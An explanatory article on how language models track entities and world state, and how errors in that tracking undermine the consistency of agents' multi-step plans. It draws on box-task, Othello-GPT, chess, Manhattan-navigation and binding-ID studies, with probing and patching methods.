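# Entity and world-state tracking in language models and the consistency of multi-step plans

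## What is state tracking, and why would a plan depend on it?

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date account of a situation as events change it, as a reader does with the characters in a novel or a chess player does with the pieces on the board. Language models need it most when they work as agents, acting in an environment over many steps and receiving an observation after each one. Each step of a long task starts from the situation left by the earlier steps, so a model that is wrong about that situation can attempt something pointless or impossible.

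*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a household agent that needs a knife. The agent comes to a table and receives an observation that includes a knife on it. It then reasons, "I still need to find a knife", and starts another search.

That mistake wastes a step or two, but others do more damage. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business, with suppliers to email and stock to manage. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, so its instructions to restock the machine failed, and the business never recovered. That model is long out of date, but the work is still hard. In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which one agent runs 20 machines, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock. We can't tell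 from a low score why an agent fell short, and losing track of the situation is only one possible reason.

### States, actions and subgoals

The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as which object is in which box. Entity tracking means following what is true of each person, object or place as a text or task goes on. It requires binding, which links a property to the right entity (the apple to Box 1, not Box 2), and state updates, which are the changes an action or event makes to the world state. A model can be good at binding but bad at updates. For example, it may recall where the apple started but miss that somebody moved it.

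Write $s_t$ for the world state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action taken there. Then

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$, the transition function, gives the state that follows. The history matters only through the state it produced. Research on automated planning describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, a tradition that goes back to a planner that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) presented in *STRIPS*. If a state is a set of facts, an action whose preconditions are all in $s_t$ deletes some facts and adds others:

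$$s_{t+1} = (s_t \setminus \text{del}(a_t)) \cup \text{add}(a_t).$$

To unlock a cellar door, an agent must stand at the door and hold the key. The action deletes "the door is locked" and adds "the door is unlocked". Everything else stays the same, including that the agent holds the key.

A subgoal is an intermediate result that a plan aims to reach before its final goal, such as having the key in hand. It is consistent if its preconditions hold in the actual world state when the plan gets to it, and if reaching it does not undo what later steps need. A plan is consistent when all its subgoals are. Planning programs use causal links to keep track of what later steps need. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* describes a causal link as the planner's commitment about how a particular precondition of a later action will come to hold. In *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, Nau calls a step a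 "threat" if it could delete such a condition before the later action needs it. For example, putting the key back in its drawer while the cellar is still locked is a threat to a plan to open the cellar.

An agent applies these tests to its own estimate of the state, $\hat{s}_t$, but whether the plan works depends on the actual state, $s_t$. Because $T$ carries over every fact that an action doesn't change, even an agent that reasons flawlessly from a wrong $\hat{s}_t$ will carry the wrong fact forward until an action overwrites it or an observation corrects it. Many wrong facts do no harm because no step depends on them, but an error about a precondition can make a step fail.

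Agents often see only part of their surroundings, so they can at best assign a probability to each possible state. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes this belief state as $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent still has to infer the belief from that history. For example, a long log may contain "the microwave is open" and, forty lines later, "the microwave is closed", and the agent has to work out which is true now. *Beyond Memory* points out that a record listing the microwave as both open and closed leaves it unclear whether a robot should open the door before putting a mug inside.

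World state is also different from a world model, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous". In one common sense, a world model is knowledge of $T$, how the world changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for approximating $T$ from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random. Neither theorem establishes whether an agent has the present state right. For example, an agent can know that taking a key out of a drawer leaves the drawer empty, but forget that it has already taken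 the key.

### The box task

Much of the research on entity tracking uses one test. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, describe in plain English seven boxes, each holding at most three objects from a list of 100 everyday nouns. Up to twelve operations follow. "Put" adds a new object to a box, "remove" takes one out, and "move" takes an object from one box to another. The text ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, such as "Box 1 contains", which the model must complete with exactly the right objects. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios and queried every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

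*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example short enough to work by hand. At the start, the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the clock and the jar are in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin, and nothing happens to them.

| Operation | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
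| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

So Box 1 contains the peach, the watch and the apple. Repeating the opening description would give only the peach. Collecting every object that appears in the same clause as "Box 1" works here, but it would fail if an operation removed something from the box.

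The same instance shows how a missed update can affect a plan. Box 1 is now full, but someone who had overlooked the watch would think it had room for one more object and might adopt the impossible subgoal of moving the clock there. The second operation would also have ruled out any plan whose last step needed the jar from Box 2.

Kim and Schuster designed the task to block shortcuts. Their objects could plausibly sit in any box, so a model gains nothing from training text in which eggs often end up in bowls. They left out any operation that empties a box, because that phrase alone would reveal the answer. In a harder version they added "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which a model can follow only if it has tracked what Box N holds at that point.

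*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) objects that such tasks are closer to solving a puzzle or executing a program than to understanding language, and tests models on stories instead. This is less of a drawback for studying plans, since an agent's log of its own actions looks rather like a list of box operations. A more important limit is that Kim and Schuster's generator produces only operations that are possible in the current state, so the model never has to notice that a precondition fails. The model also never chooses an operation itself. The box task therefore measures whether a model can work out the state, but not what it would do with that information.

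### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called its residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the box example, the text ends in "Box 1 contains the", so to predict the next word correctly, the model must get whatever it has computed about Box 1 into the vector of that last "the".

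Within a layer, attention heads carry information between tokens. A head at one token compares it with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and copies information from those with high weight. For example, a head at the final "the" might copy information from "peach". Other parts of the layer transform each token's vector separately. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a particular computation. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for a circuit that performs a version of the box task without operations, which isolates binding from state updates.

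In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the model processes "Put the watch into Box 1", it has no information about which box the question will name. It could update a stored state of all seven boxes after every operation, which is incremental tracking, or it could wait for the question and then work out the answer from the operations. Either method can produce a correct answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's vectors.

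A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from those vectors. They run the model on many texts, save the vector $x$ at a chosen token and layer, and label each vector with the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the apple is in Box 1. Then they fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the answer is yes and negative when it is no. If the probe also does well on texts it has not seen, the vectors contain the information in a form that is easy to read out.

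High accuracy can still be misleading when most test cases are trivial. Belinda Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that a probe could recover the contents of about three quarters of a set of beakers after a series of pourings and drainings. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the results and found that 87.6% of the test cases were trivial because the beaker either had not changed since the start or ended up empty, which an instruction to drain it often revealed. The probe was right on 86.8% of those cases, but on only 3.1% of the rest, where the beaker's state had changed and it still held something.

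Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The weights $w$ are part of the researchers' classifier, not the model, and there may be no later layer that reads the vector in the same way. Similarly, a thermometer can measure a room's temperature even if the heater runs on a timer and does not respond to temperature.

To find out whether the output depends on a vector, researchers change the vector. In activation patching they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, say with the peach in Box 1 in one and the pear in the other. They take the vector at some token and layer from the second run, put it in place of the corresponding vector in the first, and let the computation carry on from there. If the answer changes from "peach" to "pear", that vector carried something that decides the answer. Path patching is a finer version which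 replaces only what one component passes to another. Prakash and colleagues scored each path by

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the right answer in the normal run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ its probability after the replacement. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives −0.75, a sign that the path matters a good deal. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because another component may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

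### Four explanations of an inconsistent subgoal

Suppose an agent sets out to fetch a key from a drawer, although it took the key out ten steps ago. Its estimate of the state may be wrong because it misread an observation or missed an update. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. One model sets the subgoals and another makes the moves. The second model misreads a box as being one column too far to the right, so it pushes right twice when the correct moves were right and then up. Those moves made sense for the board as the model read it, but on the actual board they leave the box permanently stuck.

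A model may also track the state correctly but not use it. A probe would then find the key's true location in the model's vectors even though the agent walks to the drawer. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory for a similar gap, using 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old belief obsolete. It tests separately whether a model detects that the belief is out of date, rejects a question that assumes the old belief, and applies the new state unprompted in what it does next, so a model can pass the first test and fail the third.

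A model can track the state correctly, use it, and still plan badly. A Sokoban player may know where every box is but not foresee that a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Luo and colleagues gave agents an explicit, constantly checked record of the state. They found that many wrong answers in a medical diagnosis test came after the agent had received the correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

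A plan can also become inconsistent because the goal or one of the instructions no longer influences what the model does. The resulting subgoal may be achievable but conflict with the rest of the plan because it serves a different end. Real failures can combine this problem with a mistaken view of the state. In the vending run with the missing deliveries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got the rules wrong. It assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days without paying the daily fee. Its decision to close the business rested on both errors.

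One experiment is to give the agent the correct state and see whether its subgoals improve. This should help little if the plan was bad or the goal had stopped influencing the agent's choices. But an improvement does not show whether the state was missing or just unused, because restating a fact right before a decision also makes it easier to use. In the earlier example, the knife was already in the agent's text when it went looking for one. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need probes and patching, which require access to the model's internal vectors. With closed models, they can only prompt the model to describe the state. This has the same weakness as a probe, because the model may describe the situation correctly and then act on something else.

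## Do models trained only on game moves keep a picture of the board?

Researchers have used probes and edits most thoroughly on small models trained on board games, because a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) showed that simple prompts can reveal parts of the board in a transformer trained on chess moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) then examined the internal workings of Othello-GPT, a model trained on the simpler game of Othello.

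In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. The trapped discs then flip to the other color. Each move is recorded only as the square where the new disc goes, so anyone who has only the list of moves must track the flips to work out the board.

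*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying games in this family, splits the rules into a validation rule $V$, which gives the set of legal moves $V(B)$ on a board $B$, and an update rule $U$, which gives the board after a move. In planning terms, $V$ contains the preconditions and $U$ is the transition function. Othello-GPT had to learn both rules from examples.

### A model that has never seen a board

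Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers per token. It has about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it much smaller than current language models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, and its input is a list of moves such as "C5, C4, E3". The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in them indicates that C5 is next to C4 or that the squares form a grid.

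Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, and another to do the same with games from a collection of about 140,000 that people had played in tournaments. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on tournament games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate was 0.02%.

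*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the synthetic model and found that its top prediction was a legal move at 99.94% of positions. This fell to 98.67% right after a player had to pass. The move list doesn't mark passes, so after a pass the number of moves no longer shows whose turn it is.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the model by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which are small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

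| Probe | Untrained network | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe can do its own calculations, so the probe may have computed the board instead of the model. The untrained network is some evidence against this, because its vectors also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not compute the board from them. This evidence isn't conclusive, since training might have put the moves into a form from which a probe can compute the board more easily.

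Editing is a stronger test. Suppose there is a white disc on E6 and the researchers want the model to continue as if it were black. They take the vector $x$ at the latest move and adjust it until the probe reports a black disc on E6 and no other change:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the board they want, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. The method is the same one that normally trains a network, except that it changes the vector and keeps the weights fixed. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers still received information about the real board. In one example, the disc was back to its original color a layer later. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth on.

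They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits, compared with 2.68 without any edit. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model cannot have memorized the right moves for those boards, since no training game contained them. So the vectors that the probe reads help determine the model's next move.

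### Why "mine" and "yours" work when "black" and "white" fail

The linear probes had done badly because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy on the same synthetic model rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

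A four-move game shows the difference. At the start D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. The table follows E4.

| Move | Next to play | Color of E4 | Label of E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black plays C5 | White | white | mine |
| 2. White plays C4 | Black | white | yours |
| 3. Black plays E3, which flips E4 | White | black | yours |
| 4. White plays C6 | Black | black | mine |

After the second move, E4 is still white, but its label has changed because it is now black's turn. The third move changes its color but not its label. Suppose the model's vector contains a number $u$, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number $v$, which is 1 if black plays next and −1 if white does. The disc is black exactly when $uv = 1$.

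A linear probe for "black" can only compute a sum such as $au + bv + c$, which must be negative after moves 1 and 2 and positive after moves 3 and 4. But the results after moves 1 and 2 add up to $2c$, and so do the results after moves 3 and 4, and $2c$ can't be both negative and positive. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply $u$ by $v$, which is why it could find the colors.

The relative labels also suit the game, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". If researchers had stopped at the first linear probes, they might have concluded that the model had no accurate representation of the board, but a failed probe shows only that the information isn't present in a form that the probe can detect.

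High accuracy can also mislead when most test cases are trivial, as they were in the beaker data that Kim and Schuster reanalyzed. To check for this, *How High Is 0.6?* calculated how accurately the board could be predicted by assuming that discs never flip. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so it must be picking up the flips as well.

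With linear labels, editing becomes simple addition. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new label to the residual stream in each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73.

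They also found directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped, in effect recording the state update. Subtracting one of these directions moved the model's predictions most of the way toward those for a board where that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

### When the board is there but the model doesn't use it

The model's board representation doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a rough shortcut predicts them well. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions (0.11 errors against 1.99), so they suggested that several circuits work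 in parallel.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A model with one layer and one attention head made legal predictions about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer models, about as well as from the first layer of the full-size model, where its accuracy was 91%. But editing the board representation inside these one-layer models did not have the expected effect on the predicted moves. A model with four layers and one head was enough for the edits to work.

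In the full-size model, edits in the last two layers had no effect either, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the relevant information from the middle layers by that point. In both cases, the probe succeeded on vectors that could be edited without clearly changing the output.

### Chess and other models

The results on Othello-GPT came mostly from models trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on the model trained on championship games. That left open whether a model could learn the board from real games. Karvonen suspected that the championship model had too few training games, so he turned to chess, for which the website Lichess provides billions. He trained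 a model on 16 million games, about 120 times as many as in the main collection of human Othello games. He fed it each game one character at a time in standard chess notation.

The larger of his two models, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. His linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either color). They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

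For the editing test, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, and sampled new moves. If the model now treated the piece as gone, its moves should be legal on a board without it. They were legal 92% of the time, up from 41% without the edit. The result is less clean than in Othello. Deleting one pawn also blurred the positions of the other pawns, so some of the remaining errors may come from the edit itself.

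Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the Othello result depends on the type of model. They trained seven existing language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar. The Othello result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the original network.

### One procedure or many local rules?

These results don't show how a model works out the board. A programmer would store the board and apply $U$ after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this over a 60-move game, because each update depends on the result of the one before and so needs at least one more layer. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to compute much of the board in parallel from the list of moves. Researchers also study this limitation with long chains of permutations.

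Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the model in 2024 found many narrow rules. One neuron in its second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The four squares lie in a line, so the rule fits the case where a player captures B4 and C4 between a new disc on A4 and an old one on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owns the disc on D4, and when it is wrong, later layers have to correct it. It also covers only those squares, so the same capture one line over needs another neuron. The researchers' best guess was that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out a compact general procedure alongside it.

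In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons whose activity follows rules about the board. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In the layer they number 5, where many neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

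Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one particular pattern, such as the diagonal that makes H3 legal. Excluding the middle of the board, the move's probability fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern. This happened in only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons respond to specific patterns, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They suggest that these may include circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and don't follow rules of this kind. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes flips more generally, by a direction, the number of discs to flip, and the disc at the far end of the line.

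The squares also turn out to have more in common than a collection of separate rules would suggest. A linear probe for the whole board consists of 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each pairing of a square with a label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these could come from a smaller set of parts. They gave each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$, and represented a board as

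$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top},$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. Each term binds a label to a square. To find out whether square $s$ has label $c$, the probe computes $r_s^{\top} B f_c$ and compares the result with those for the other two labels.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, using a little over half the parameters of the ordinary linear probe. When the linear probe was compressed to the same size by a standard method, it reached only 85%. Squares that are close together on the board also tended to have similar vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbors among the vectors were also its neighbors on the board, far more than when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial encodings. Lee and colleagues found a structure in the directions that a probe can read, but they don't claim that the model itself computes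 with these products.

I see no contradiction, because many narrow rules can write their results in a shared format. The disagreement is about whether a model built from such rules should be called a "world model". Plan consistency depends more on whether the rules still give the right state in unfamiliar situations. Unlike a general procedure, a collection of narrow rules may have gaps that ordinary test games seldom reveal.

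### Valid steps on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps without examining the model's internals. Their tests apply to any world with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

They first show that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states. A test has to check more than one move ahead to detect that the program isn't tracking the board.

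Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. The compression test checks whether a model respects this. For a model that gives driving directions, it works as follows:

1. Choose a state, which here means a current intersection and a destination.
2. Find two different routes that lead to that intersection.
3. Give the model one route and sample 30 continuations, using only turns to which it assigns a probability above 1%.
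4. Give it the other route and check whether every turn in those continuations still gets more than 1%.
5. Score the pair 0 if any turn fails and 1 if all pass, then average over many states.

The distinction test checks whether a model tells two different states apart. Suppose a driver can go north twice from one corner but only once from another. A single "north" is legal at both, so it takes the sequence "north, north" to distinguish them. The researchers collect the shortest sequences that are possible from the first state but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after a history leading to the first state but rejects after one leading to the second. Precision is the share of the sequences the model accepts after only the first history that are in fact possible from only the first state.

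Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and taxi data for the pickup and drop-off points. One learned from shortest paths, another from "noisy" shortest paths that imitated traffic, and the third from random walks. All three scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

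The new tests gave different results. The table includes the two Othello models, which Vafa and colleagues tested in the same way. The last column gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid when each of the model's choices had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
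| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

They also drew the map that the directions implied. Their program used real streets whenever it could and invented one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and others that would need flyovers. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, and drew a map from those. It was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

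Detours most closely resemble what an agent faces when an action has an unexpected result. The destination stays the same and a valid route always remains, but the model has to continue from the car's actual location. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid, but this fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one. This is a simple failure of plan consistency, because the model proposes turns that don't exist at the car's location. The probe's success in reading the location on ordinary routes did not predict this failure.

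The results also complicate the case against world models. The synthetic Othello-GPT passes every test in the table, even though it may well be a bag of heuristics. In both domains, the models that handled detours had trained on random sequences, which include positions that a sensible driver or an expert player would seldom reach. Varied training data seems to matter more here than elegant computation. The random-walk model failed the compression test half the time but handled the 10% detours without trouble. Its success rate fell to 74% only when random turns replaced 75% of its choices.

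The compression test can also be too strict. A model trained on expert games may reasonably use the opening to guess how skilled the players are. It might then give a move a 2% probability after one history and 0.5% after another that leads to the same board. The test counts this as an error even if the model tracks the board correctly. This can't explain failures on the detour test, which counts only illegal moves, and the championship model failed that test too.

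Vafa and colleagues adapted their tests for general language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when given two sets of statements that left the same seatings possible, it usually gave different answers about which further statements could be true, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the result shows that networks much larger than those trained on game moves can also answer correctly without a coherent state.

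### What the model carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the world state when it learns a new task. They gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few labeled examples, and examined its predictions for the rest. They repeated this with many random labelings. If the model generalizes by state, it should make the same prediction for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards.

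The Othello models did this only weakly. They tended to group boards by their legal next moves, so they made similar guesses for different boards with the same $V(B)$. That grouping makes sense because they were trained only to predict the next move. A transformer trained on planetary orbits had a similar weakness. It predicted orbits accurately, but after further training to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

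This doesn't overturn the probe results, because a model can represent a distinction and still give it little weight when it learns something new. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones three moves later. A model can often predict the next move without distinguishing these boards, but it needs to distinguish them to plan ahead.

### From game models to language models and plans

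Othello is close to an ideal setting for state tracking because the board always has 64 squares, every token reports a real move, and nearly every prediction depends on the board. Ordinary text keeps introducing new people and objects, leaves things out and sometimes contradicts itself, and most of its words can be predicted without tracking the state it describes. Experiments on game models prove that next-token training can produce a world state that a model uses. They don't establish that a general language model does the same when it reads a story or acts in a kitchen, so researchers also probe language models as they act as agents. The failures may not carry over to general models either, since a general model has much more varied training data than the shortest-path model and can write out its reasoning.

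Predicting legal moves also requires no plan. In the synthetic games, every legal move was equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each the same probability. Othello-GPT must determine which moves' preconditions hold, but nothing in this training favors one legal move over another. Even with a perfect representation of the board, it would choose among the legal moves at random.

To some extent, Karvonen's chess model chooses moves that help it win, because it was trained on games by people who were trying to win. Its larger version won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen found that the model estimates the players' skill, and he built a "skill vector" by subtracting its average activity in games between weak players from that in games between strong ones. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won only 16.7% of the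 time. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 5.9%. Karvonen tentatively suggests that random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. He sized the edits so that at least 98% of the moves stayed legal whether he raised or lowered the skill. Much of the bad play therefore came from poor choices among legal moves, which a better record of the board would not have fixed.

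## How does a language model link an object to the right place?

Othello has so few squares and labels that a model can have a separate direction for each pairing. That won't work for ordinary text, where the next sentence can put any object in any box. A language model has to form each pairing as it processes the text. It also has to keep the pairing in its vectors, because its weights stay fixed.

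The binding problem is how to store which object goes with which place. Suppose the apple is in Box 1 and the peach is in Box 2. A list of the words "apple", "peach", "Box 1" and "Box 2" would be the same if the fruits changed places, so it doesn't record which fruit is in which box.

### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks both members of a pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. Their main test used short texts that place each person in the capital of a different country, say Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. Number the pairs from 0, and call the person in pair $k$ the entity $E_k$ and the country the attribute $A_k$. The hypothesis is that the model's vectors at these tokens are sums:

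$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k).$$

The first term represents the word, and the second is the tag. The tags $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$ need not be identical, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If so, replacing one vector should change one fact. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for "France" with those for the first country in a different text. LLaMA-30B then paired Alice with the new country and still paired Bob with Thailand. They also altered the model's position signals so that Alice's and Bob's vectors swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model isn't simply pairing each person with the nearest country.

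A more direct test swaps the tags and leaves the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over 500 samples. The words differ from text to text and roughly cancel out, which leaves $\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this to the vector for "France" gives it Bob's tag:

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1).$$

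They subtracted the same amount from "Thailand" and did the equivalent for the two people. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A second edit restored the original pairs, whereas it should have made matters worse if the edits had merely damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

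The tags also work outside the task they come from. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a task about colored shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the original tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with short biographies gave 47%. Every sufficiently large model they tested in two families used binding IDs, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

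### What the tag encodes

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tag largely records order of appearance in the text. They used the box task without operations and looked for the directions along which the vectors for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one of these directions matched the order of the boxes.

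In one example, the boxes contain, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. Dai and colleagues moved the vector for the first box, Box Z, along the order direction in equal steps, and the model's answer for that box changed from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The model repeated "map" and skipped "coat" because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

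This is consistent with the experiment in which swapping positions hardly mattered, because order is different from position in the text. Adding filler words at the start moves every box further along without changing which comes first. When Feng and Steinhardt moved Alice's vector, its tag moved with it and still marked her as the first person.

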